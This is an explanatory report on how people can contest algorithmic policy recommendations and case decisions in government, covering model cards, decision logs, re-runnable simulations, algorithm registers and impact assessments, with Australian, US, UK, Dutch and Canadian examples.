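# Contesting algorithmic policy recommendations: documented assumptions, decision logs and re-runnable simulations in government

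## What algorithms recommend to governments, and what a challenge requires

Governments use computer models and artificial intelligence (AI) to produce two kinds of output. A policy recommendation is a model's proposal for a rule or setting that would apply to many people, such as a tax schedule, a benefit formula or a permit limit. A case decision concerns one person or organisation, and an algorithm either makes it alone or prepares it for an official. Both kinds of output can be wrong, and contestability is the practical ability of affected people to test an output, dispute it before someone with the power to change it, and get it corrected.

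Records that can help people challenge an algorithm's recommendation include documents that state a model's assumptions, logs of decisions and of changes to the model, uncertainty ranges around estimates, and simulations that outsiders can run again. How useful these records are in a dispute depends a good deal on which of two kinds of output people are disputing, because the law treats the two very differently.

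### Decisions about one person and rules for everyone

Australia's home-care programme for older people, Support at Home, sets funding case by case. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes a rules-based algorithm that then sorts people into funding levels. The eight levels range from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire*, and a difference of one level changes a person's funding by between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year. A person who thinks the level is wrong can ask for a review, and about 800 people had done so by April 2026.

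One algorithm that recommends policy is SweetREX, an AI tool that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, presented to staff at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. The tool would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers would review the suggestions and agency staff would make the final decision. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, which draws on documents released under freedom-of-information law, reports that the instructions made deletion the default and required staff who disagreed to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet. HUD's inventory of its AI uses does not list the tool. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, the official journal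 of US rules, shows whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule because of SweetREX.

The idea has spread beyond one department. Dnevni avaz's *Trampova administracija koristi alat umjetne inteligencije kako bi smanjila polovinu saveznih propisa*, citing the Washington Post, described a DOGE tool designed to review about 200,000 federal rules and recommend cutting about 100,000. One HUD official said the tool had misread the law in several cases. A bill before Congress would make such reviews annual and let the agency concerned decide on each rule the AI flags, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026).

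The Australian applicant can appeal because a case decision has an addressee, a date and a result that someone can check against the rule. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a US agency makes a decision about an individual, constitutional due process often requires a chance to contest it. A policy recommendation is advice that officials are free to ignore. It is not addressed to the people it would affect, and they may never hear of it. By the time it affects them, a legislature or minister has turned it into a rule, and an ordinary appeal concerns whether an official applied that rule correctly.

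People do have a way to challenge some general rules. According to Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, a US agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule with a detailed justification, and courts can set the rule aside if it is arbitrary. *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) explains that an agency must repeat this process to change a rule, and that people can go to court if it does not. So a repeal that began with SweetREX would still have to go through public comment and could be challenged in court.

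But this procedure applies to the rule, and a recommendation can influence an earlier step, when officials choose which rules to reopen. The Notice & Comment blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation lists that choice among the points where agencies could use AI. Agencies may also use a model at the comment stage. Student Defense (2025), a US legal advocacy group, sued the Department of Education over its alleged use of AI to review and answer public comments.

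In practice the two kinds of output are stages of one process. An email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explains that Australian officials must classify each person by criteria, methods or procedures that general rules prescribe. Human assessors cannot override the result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that this was also a policy choice, which a Senate hearing was told dates from the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. An older person who appeals against a funding level is disputing the last stage, but much of what produced the level comes from earlier stages.

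### An actor, a forum and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Governments often answer demands for accountability by publishing something, but this definition requires more than publication. Nobody can oblige a model to justify itself, so the agency that uses it has to answer for it.

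Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires at least the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who say it does, since otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against government, often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. They expose a failing, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency.

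The aged-care dispute has followed that path. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman made ten recommendations, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. One was for a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that in November a Senate committee also called for the law to be changed to permit human overrides. The department has had to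 explain itself and has heard a judgement, but the government and parliament will decide whether the law changes.

Two common practices, transparency and consultation, fail the test. Publishing a model's documentation gives a forum something to work with but does not create one. Consultation comes before the decision and involves no justification, judgement or consequences. On this reading, the American comment period is consultation, and accountability begins with the court that may strike the rule down. The distinction is not sharp, though, because an agency that expects a hostile judge has reason to take the comments seriously.

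### Explaining a decision and contesting it

Bovens places a duty to explain at the start of the relationship, and much regulation of algorithms stops there. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), an independent researcher's paper that includes a survey of 168 legal cases, separates explanation from contestation. Explanation is one-way communication in which the organisation chooses what to say about why a decision came out as it did. In contestation, the affected person directs an inquiry into whether the decision was correct. Someone who learns that "your risk score was 0.73" has an explanation of a sort, but to contest the score they would need to verify the inputs and the calculation, compare the result with similar cases, and test whether a different input changes the outcome.

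Landau and colleagues also hold that contestability takes more than explanation, and they add a legal point. Suppose a programme pays for treatment that is a "medical necessity" and the software checks, say, six factors. A patient with a right to contest the refusal must be able to argue from a seventh factor that bears on the legal standard, even if the software has no field for it. Even a perfect explanation of how the software combined the six factors would not help that patient.

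Explanation still matters. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 European experts on AI regulation, who often treated understanding as a precondition for contesting a decision. Two senses of "explanation" also emerged from the interviews. A descriptive explanation covers how the system works technically. A normative one gives the reasons and norms behind the decision and the system's use, including who is in charge. Lawyers tend to want normative explanations, while engineers tend to supply descriptive ones. It is less clear whether explanations prompt people to object. Schmude and colleagues cite one earlier study in which explanations alone did not lead participants to question the decision process, and another in which explanations of what would have changed the outcome did.

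The same interviews distinguish individual from collective challenges. In an individual challenge, a person disputes the decision in their own case. In a collective one, a group disputes the pattern of decisions or the system itself, for example through a class action or a campaign by a civil-society organisation. Which type of challenge can work depends on the kind of error. Landau and colleagues list several: false or incomplete data about the person, software that misstates the law, biased training data, an official who misreads the output, and the errors that any probabilistic tool produces even when everyone does their job. A claimant can spot a wrong income figure in a letter, but the effects of biased training data show up, if at all, across thousands of files.

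The 14 experts discussed a real system of this second sort, a statistical model that the French family-benefits agency uses to predict welfare fraud. It covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. Asked to advise a fictional claimant whom the model had flagged, one expert said she "doesn't stand a chance", because the indicators counted against people like her and she could do hardly anything about them. Several thought that individual challenges would achieve little until someone settled the underlying policy. One expert also expected that an office that opened its channels properly would be overwhelmed with requests. These are a small group's judgements about a hypothetical claimant, and they do not measure how such challenges turn out. The reasoning still extends to any case decision that correctly applies a bad rule.

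Individual complaints can support a collective case. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. They also want agencies to give public notice before adopting an automated system, so that people can object to the design before it harms many of them.

### Where challenges fail

Stewart sorts the obstacles into five failure points, each of which needs a different repair.

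| What is missing | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | An applicant receives a rejection with no explanation | A duty to explain |
| Evidence | An applicant hears "insufficient credit history" and cannot verify it | Access to material for checking, comparing and testing |
| A forum | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal | A mandatory appeal route |
| A standard | Reviewers have unlimited discretion and no criteria for success | Published standards and a system of precedents |
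| A remedy | A bureau admits an error and leaves the record as it was | Mandatory correction |

Stewart thinks most research and regulation concentrates on missing reasons. The scheme sorts cases but does not measure which failure is most common. That would be hard to measure, because someone who never learns the reasons for a decision may never bring a case that could be counted. Stewart also treats the five as a sequence in which each stage requires the one before, but politics can bypass it. In 2021, California's unemployment agency locked out large numbers of people in a hunt for fraud. Public outcry and pressure from legislators got the lockouts reversed without any contest over evidence.

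The Australian system has trouble at several of these points. The Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how answers become results. The department published material about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment. A review process exists, but the government does not plan to open a route for exceptional circumstances until January 2027. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so we don't know how many people ought to win a review. A tenant who lost a protection on SweetREX's advice would probably not know there had been any advice to challenge.

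### Four records and the questions they serve

Good records can supply reasons and evidence, but law and institutions have to provide the forums, standards and remedies. Each type of record suits a different question, as an invented example can illustrate. A government pays a heating subsidy of 500 euros to each eligible household that claims it, and a model recommends paying more to fewer households.

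| Invented heating subsidy | Present rule | Model's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible households | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Take-up (share that claims) | 70% | 70% |
| Households paid | 70,000 | 56,000 |
| Payment per household | 500 euros | 600 euros |
| Total cost | 35.0 million euros | 33.6 million euros |

The saving is 1.4 million euros. If take-up is the same in every group, 14,000 households that now claim the subsidy lose 500 euros each (7.0 million in total), and the other 56,000 gain 100 euros each (5.6 million). A household that the ministry turns away under the new rule could appeal on the ground that officials got its income wrong, but the appeal would not reopen the decision to exclude 20,000 households.

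Anyone who wants to dispute the recommendation itself needs to know what the modellers assumed. Their assumptions belong in a document such as a model card, a short structured statement of a model's purpose, data, performance, assumptions and limits. Here it should disclose that the model assumes take-up stays at 70% even though the payment rises by a fifth. This assumption is open to doubt because a bigger payment may persuade more households to claim.

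As each household's case is handled, a decision log records the inputs, system version, output and human action. A change log records each change to the model, its data or its recommendation, with the date, reason and effect. If someone in the ministry tightened the eligibility test a week before publication, a complete change log would show it.

An uncertainty range shows how sure the modellers are by giving an interval around the 1.4 million, together with its probability or the assumptions that produce it. The saving is only 4% of the subsidy's current cost, so a fairly small error in either total could eliminate it.

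To answer the remaining question, "what if?", an outsider needs to run the model again with different assumptions or inputs, which is called replay. A tenants' association could enter a higher take-up and see how the saving changed, much as outsiders can run the Dutch government's nitrogen calculator. Reproduction is more limited: someone runs the same code on the same inputs and gets the same result. Landau and colleagues consider it crucial for case decisions and call for version control and thorough records so that an agency can still reproduce a decision when someone challenges it. In the subsidy example, reproduction would return 33.6 million euros again and confirm the ministry's calculation, but the result would still depend on the doubtful 70% figure.

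## Documents that state a model's assumptions

Assumptions like the 70% take-up figure for the heating subsidy often appear in a line of code or a spreadsheet cell that nobody outside the modelling team reads. Researchers have designed several standard documents to disclose such assumptions. The best known is the model card, which comes from machine learning.

### What a model card contains

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that whoever releases a trained model should also publish a model card, which describes the model in nine sections over one or two pages. The idea came partly from electronics, where manufacturers supply datasheets showing how a component performs under different test conditions.

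| Section | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and what type it is |
| Intended use | The purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses that do not suit the model |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may change its performance |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, the decision thresholds and the method for estimating uncertainty |
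| Evaluation data | The test data and the reason for choosing them |
| Training data | The data the model learned from, or a basic outline if they are confidential |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice on use |

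Much of the card covers performance, which developers should report separately for each group because an average can hide errors that fall mostly on a few people. One of the example cards covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. A card for a model that flags suspicious benefit claims could likewise show whether the model wrongly flags single parents more often than couples.

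Some of the shorter entries also matter in a dispute. The developer's name lets readers look for a conflict of interest. The decision threshold is the score at which the model's output becomes a "yes", and the developer has to explain why they chose it. Mitchell and colleagues expected people affected by a model to read its card and use it when seeking a remedy.

### What a policy model needs in addition

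A smile detector can be tested against known answers, but nobody can yet check the subsidy model's estimate, because it is the cost of a rule that has never applied. Modellers can test how well the model would have predicted past years, but people are more likely to dispute the choices and assumptions behind it. The model card has no dedicated place for several of these.

The most important is the objective, meaning the quantity that the model tries to make as large or as small as possible. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that identical traffic models will suggest different routes depending on whether the objective is arrival time or fuel consumption. Suppose the subsidy model's objective is the lowest cost to the ministry. The proposal then beats the present rule by 1.4 million euros. But some households gain 5.6 million from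 the change and others lose 7.0 million, and the objective could count those sums too:

score = saving + (*a* × households' gains) − (*b* × households' losses)

The weights *a* and *b* express how much a euro in a household's budget matters compared with a euro in the ministry's. If both are 0, the proposal scores 1.4 million. If both are 1, it scores 1.4 + 5.6 − 7.0 = 0, because the new rule only moves money around. Data cannot settle what *b* should be. If it rises to 1.2, on the view that a euro lost hurts one household more than a euro gained helps another, the score falls to −1.4 million and the model would recommend keeping the present rule.

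The document should also list the model's assumptions about behaviour, with a source for each. A take-up rate might come from a survey, last winter's claims or an official's guess, and a critic would challenge each differently. The document should also list the groups and effects that the model leaves out, since leaving something out has the same effect on the result as setting it to zero. For example, a household survey may miss people who live in hostels, and a model of the ministry's costs will miss illness in cold homes.

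Readers should be able to find out who commissioned the work and who chose the options, because a model that compares two rules cannot recommend a third. The document should also state the conditions under which officials should stop relying on the advice, since a calculation that holds at one energy price may fail at another.

### What later documents add

Several later designs include parts of this list. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) covers the organisation and procedures around a model as well as the model itself. Its system card is an audit scorecard, unlike the safety reports that AI companies publish under the same name. An auditor rates a system on 56 criteria about its data, model, code and use, and displays the ratings as coloured arcs from red to green. One criterion requires records detailed enough to trace a later problem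 to a particular design decision and the people responsible for it. Others concern remedies for unexpected harm and a way for affected people to give feedback. A system fails on human oversight if no human can overrule its output, so Australia's aged-care algorithm, which assessors cannot override, would probably fail.

The ratings need to be based on agreed standards, which Gursoy and Kakadiaris leave to future work. A green arc for "model documentation" would also be of little use to the tenants' association, which needs to see the 70% figure itself.

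Gilbert and colleagues designed Reward Reports for systems that keep learning after launch or that their owners keep updating. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much "reward" as possible. The report comes closest to what a policy model needs because it is built around the objective. Designers state which metrics the system optimises, why they chose them and where the metrics came from, such as a government agency. If they combined several terms into one score, they explain how they scaled each term. They also list metrics that they monitor but do not optimise, and explain why.

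The rest of a Reward Report gives the dates during which the objective applies, a timetable for reviewing the report, events that should trigger an earlier review, and a changelog. One suggested trigger is a demand for an audit from a group that has been given the power to make one. The report needs regular review because a system can change the conditions it was built for. If the ministry refitted its subsidy model to new claims every winter, the higher payment would have changed who claims, so the model would be fitted partly to its own effects.

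Agent simulations, in which many simulated people or firms act and react, had a documentation standard before any of these. Ecologists published the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) in 2006, and *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) revised it. Its seven elements cover the model's purpose, the simulated entities and their variables, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting conditions, the input data and the detailed submodels. The description should be full enough for a reader to rebuild the model without its code. The revision also encourages modellers to state which literature each parameter value came from and why, which data they derived it from, or how they calibrated it. The subsidy's take-up figure needs this kind of entry.

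ODD relies mainly on ordinary prose, and Grimm and colleagues admit that some descriptions are too sloppy or incomplete for anyone to rebuild the model. They say this happens because authors tend to describe the model they have in mind instead of the program that runs. He (2026), in *VISA*, replaces the prose with eight linked tables and 19 consistency rules that a computer can check. *VISA* tests this format by rebuilding other people's models from their tables in a different programming language, which worked for two of them. A third passed all 19 checks but could not be reproduced from its tables because it depended on a proprietary software library and unavailable data. *ODD+LLM* (2026) proposes a further extension for simulations whose agents are language models.

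*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) describes a format for writing the operating rules of a single AI agent so that software can read and enforce them. "Policy" here means those rules, not public policy. A card for a bank's payments agent, for example, lets it make certain low-risk payments, requires it to refer riskier ones to a human and forbids it to pay anyone under sanctions.

The format would still suit a policy recommendation. Each card has an owner and a version number, and can carry start and expiry dates. Any exception to the rules needs an approver, a justification and a time limit. A program checks that the card is complete and consistent, and readers can compare two versions automatically. If the ministry had raised its take-up assumption from 68% to 70% between drafts, the comparison would show it. None of these four designs has a separate field for who commissioned the advice,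 so a ministry would have to add one.

### A card for the heating subsidy

Borrowing from all of them, the ministry in the invented example could publish the following card.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Pay 600 euros to each claimant among 80,000 eligible households, in place of 500 euros among 100,000 |
| Commissioned by | The ministry's budget office, which also chose the two rules to compare |
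| Responsible for the card | Head of the modelling unit; version 1.0 |
| Objective (contestable) | Lowest total cost to the ministry. Households' gains and losses have a weight of zero |
| Take-up (contestable) | 70% under both rules. Source at 500 euros: last winter's claims. Source at 600 euros: none, modellers' assumption |
| Groups left out | Households missing from the ministry's income data |
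| Effects left out | Unpaid energy bills, illness in cold homes, the cost of handling appeals |
| Estimated result | 33.6 million euros instead of 35.0 million, a saving of 1.4 million |
| Advice lapses | After one winter, or earlier if take-up passes 72.9% |

The last line follows from the take-up line. If all 80,000 eligible households claimed 600 euros, the subsidy would cost 48 million euros, so the actual cost is 48 million multiplied by take-up. That equals the present 35.0 million when take-up is 72.9%. A rise in take-up of three percentage points would therefore eliminate the saving, and at 75% the new rule would cost 36.0 million, a million more than the old one. If the tenants' association could show that similar increases elsewhere had brought in that many extra claimants, it would undermine the ministry's case using the ministry's own calculation.

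Better evidence about claimants would not resolve a dispute over the objective. Someone who thinks the losses of 14,000 households should count disagrees with the ministry about what the subsidy is for, and has to persuade a minister or a parliament. The card helps by showing that the objective was a choice and that the budget office has already made it.

### How completely developers fill in their cards

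A real ministry might leave the awkward parts of such a document blank. Much of the evidence on how people fill in these documents comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An early count, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined 32,111 model cards from 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation.

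In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models whose trained parameters are public. They found model cards for 498 of them and safety-specific fields in 376 of those cards. The cards' coverage varied by developer but not meaningfully by the model's popularity. Many safety statements were too vague to test, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" with no account of what tests the developer ran or what failures they revealed.

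In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to extract documentation from Hugging Face for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

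Some of these gaps probably come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any model, whereas *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards covered intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 60% listed unsuitable uses. The percentages vary with the sample and the method, but developers generally document technical facts more often than limits.

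Developers on Hugging Face mostly write for other developers, so a ministry that is legally required to complete a public register entry or an impact assessment may behave differently. Some of the reasons for poor documentation would still apply to a ministry, though. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 papers with evidence on their use. Staff often get little credit for writing documents that mainly help other people. Under time pressure, they copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions unanswered. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) also cites a qualitative study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they recorded.

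### Accuracy, age and hidden value choices

Even a complete model card is its author's own account. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the writer's integrity, and also recommended outside audits. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how complete a card was and how well the model performed, so thorough documentation is not a reliable sign of a good model.

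To verify the subsidy card, someone has to compare it with the program and the data, because automatic checks are not enough. Mavračić's checker can confirm that a card expires after it takes effect, but not that a risk threshold is sensible. A similar checker for the subsidy card would accept a take-up of either 7% or 70%. The comparison is easier when the card makes precise claims that could turn out to be false, such as "take-up stays at 70% when the payment rises to 600 euros", rather than vague ones such as "household behaviour may vary".

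An accurate model card can also become misleading when the model changes. Mitchell and colleagues' other example is a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its developers had reduced the problem by the fifth. A reader with only the first card would be wrong about the later model. Software can update some technical entries, but Winecoff and Bogen note that it is poor at supplying the reasons behind design decisions. People have to maintain those by hand, so the entries that matter most for accountability are also the most likely to be out of date.

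A harder problem is that a card can record a value choice as a technical setting. The smile detector's card, for example, gives a decision threshold of 0.5. Mitchell and colleagues observe that in surveillance, the people doing the watching may want few missed suspects, while the people they watch may want few false alarms. Moving the threshold usually helps one group at the other's expense. Gilbert and colleagues go further and say that for many systems, choosing what to optimise is a political decision.

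The subsidy card's template has a line for the objective, so readers can easily see that households' losses have zero weight. In a long list of parameters, they might take that weight for a detail best left to the modellers. The list might also omit it entirely, because a program that minimises the ministry's costs has no setting for households' losses, and an author could list every setting in the code without mentioning them.

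Supporters reply that documentation forces people to make choices consciously and records who made them. The evidence on whether it makes people think is mixed. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen review, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to work out what to do about them. But in a project with Wikipedia communities, people with different interests made more informed decisions about the system's design when they wrote the documentation together. Overall, Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documentation improves governance.

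The argument about responsibility is stronger. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs an identifiable actor. Without a signed entry, the ministry can say the 70% came from the modellers, and the modellers can say they followed the ministry's brief. The entry has to be written when the decision is made, because people forget what they don't record during development and tend to make mistakes when they reconstruct it later. If the template has a box for the source of each assumption, a journalist or a judge can see when the ministry has left one empty and ask the person who signed the card why.

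## What public registers and impact assessments disclose

A ministry has more reason to fill in the awkward parts of a document if it must publish the result. Several governments now require publication, usually through policy rather than statute. Some keep an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithmic systems they use, with a standard entry for each. Others require officials to complete an impact assessment before using a system. This questionnaire or report rates the system's risks and sets the safeguards it needs. New York City goes further by requiring private employers to publish audits of their hiring software.

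| Regime | What the body must publish | Who checks | What happens if it fails to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK algorithm register | A record of each tool within scope | Departments identify their own tools; the Government Digital Service runs the register | The department may have to explain itself when it seeks approval for spending |
| Canadian impact assessment | The completed questionnaire and the resulting risk level | The Treasury Board Secretariat, plus a peer reviewer above the lowest level | The Treasury Board decides |
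| Australian AI transparency statements | A general account of how the agency uses AI | The Digital Transformation Agency collects the links | Nothing |
| US federal AI inventory | A yearly list of AI uses | The agency's chief AI officer and the White House budget office | The agency must stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards, unless its own AI officer grants a waiver |
| Dutch algorithm register | An entry for each important algorithm, though no statute required it in 2024 | The Court of Audit, from time to time | Criticism in an audit report |
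| New York City hiring law | A summary of a yearly bias audit | The city's consumer and worker protection department | Fines of up to 1,500 dollars per violation |

### Policy models are mostly out of scope

The UK's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), combines a template with a public collection of completed records. Ministers made it mandatory for central government in February 2024. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool, in pilot or full use, that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The decisions covered are operational ones about particular people, organisations or groups, so analytical models that support broad policy-making are typically out of scope.

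In the policy's examples, a statistical model that estimates overall demand for a public service needs no record, but the QCOVID model falls within scope because officials used it in February 2021 to add individual patients to the list of people who should shield from the coronavirus. By the same reasoning, a British ministry would probably not have to register a model it used to choose between the two heating subsidies, but probably would have to register a complex program that judged which households qualified.

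Canada's impact assessment is similarly limited to systems that make or support administrative decisions. National inventories of AI are broader in principle, but the US housing department's inventory omits SweetREX, the tool that recommended which regulations to delete. Someone who wants to dispute a policy recommendation will therefore seldom learn of it from a register. Registers and impact assessments are more useful to someone disputing a decision in an individual case.

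### How Canada turns answers into a risk level

Canadian federal departments complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they start designing a system and again before they launch it. They must publish the final version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, the steps the department has taken to manage the risk.

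The points for risk add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (currently 62 of 77), it deducts 15% from the raw score. The department then divides the result by the maximum of 169 to get a percentage, which falls into one of four levels.

| Level | Expected impact | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
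| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

A system with 90 risk points scores 53% and is in Level III. With enough mitigation points, its score drops to 76.5 points, or 45%, which moves it to Level II. The level determines how much outside review and human involvement the department must arrange.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model in the unemployment insurance programme. Officers often need to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a past claim, and about 300,000 such tasks arise each year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the claims where it expects no change. The department scored the system as follows.

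| Subject of the questions | Risk points |
|---|---|
| Consequence of not introducing the system | 2 |
| Type of decision (social assistance) | 1 |
| Degree of automation (partial) | 2 |
| Reversibility and duration of the effects | 2 |
| Effects on rights, dignity, health, finances and the environment | 5 |
| Use of personal information | 6 |
| Several data sources and links to other IT systems | 8 |
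| Security, control and collection of the data | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, which appears to match an older scoring guide from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat with maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. On that scale, the system's 30 risk points are 24%, which puts it in Level I. The department earned 29 mitigation points, or 63%, which was too few for the deduction.

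Eighteen of the 30 points come from questions about data. A link to another IT system adds four points, while the department's judgement that the model would have little or no effect on claimants' finances adds one. The score therefore measures the complexity of the system's data at least as much as the harm a mistake could do.

The score is also sensitive to single answers. Answering "yes" to whether the project is in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation adds three points. The department answered "no". A "yes" would have raised the score to 33, or 26%, and moved the system to Level II. An earlier set of Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a similar model that the department ran once to clear a backlog, records a "yes" to the same question. That model scored only 27 but reached Level II under the scoring then in force.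 The department therefore needed a peer review and a plain-language public notice, and had to give an explanation with any refusal. For the later model, it needed neither the review nor the notice. The later form gives no reason for the changed answer.

Nobody seems to have checked the answers for consistency either. In the risk section, the department reported that the later system connects to other IT systems, which counted four points against it. In the mitigation section, it earned a point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other. Both answers could be true only if "system" means different things in the two questions.

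The Secretariat oversees compliance and can ask for evidence, but departments answer the questions themselves. Its instructions tell officials who don't know an answer to pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because an unconfirmed safeguard earns no points. But on the risk questions, a department that has not investigated a danger gets a lower risk score than one that has found it.

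### Systems missing from the lists

The British register was nearly empty for its first three years. In *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the Government Digital Service counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that there were 125 by April 2026, all but nine of which had appeared since the start of 2025. The voluntary standard had produced few records, but officials greatly increased the number by making it mandatory and actively pursuing compliance.

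It is harder to tell how complete the list is. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that departments met a target of publishing records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March 2025. The target left out the many public bodies that departments sponsor, as well as any tool that a department had overlooked or judged out of scope. The mandate also does not cover the police, who are operationally independent of government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request listed two police records in total.

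The penalty for leaving a tool out is mild. A department seeking approval for certain digital spending has to explain how it is meeting the commitment to publish. Answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

Readers of a public register cannot tell from it which systems are missing, so measuring the gap requires a separate count. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out. They reported 433, of which only 5% were in the public algorithm register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433. Some of the unregistered systems were experiments or minor office tools that a citizen would have no reason to challenge, so the 5% figure overstates how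 much the register's gaps affect people disputing decisions.

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the federal government's more than 200 organisations. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and 44% were still in development. These figures suggest that organisations were willing to list many translation aids, chatbots and research assistants.

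Chinook was one tool that the study could not find under its own name. It condenses visa applications so that immigration officers can process them faster, and lawyers have complained that it encourages generic refusals. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports that the immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), maintains that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel and not AI. The department may well be right, which is a reason to define a register's scope by how tools affect decisions and not by their technology. The British definition comes closer to this because it covers any complex algorithm that significantly influences a decision.

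*Bureaucratic Silences* cites a count by Western University's Starling Centre of 303 automated tools in Canadian government, only 4% of which had a public government impact assessment. Some of those tools may not have needed one, so the figure does not measure non-compliance.

Australian agencies publish their own AI transparency statements. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) reports a search for these statements six months after the February 2025 deadline. The search found 110 statements, but none for 30 bodies that the policy requiring them might cover. There was no public list of the bodies that had to publish, so it was unclear from public sources whether those 30 were obliged to. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, regarded 92 agencies as bound by it and compliant.

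For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, staff at the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. They checked whether an ordinary member of the public could find out that an agency was doing so.

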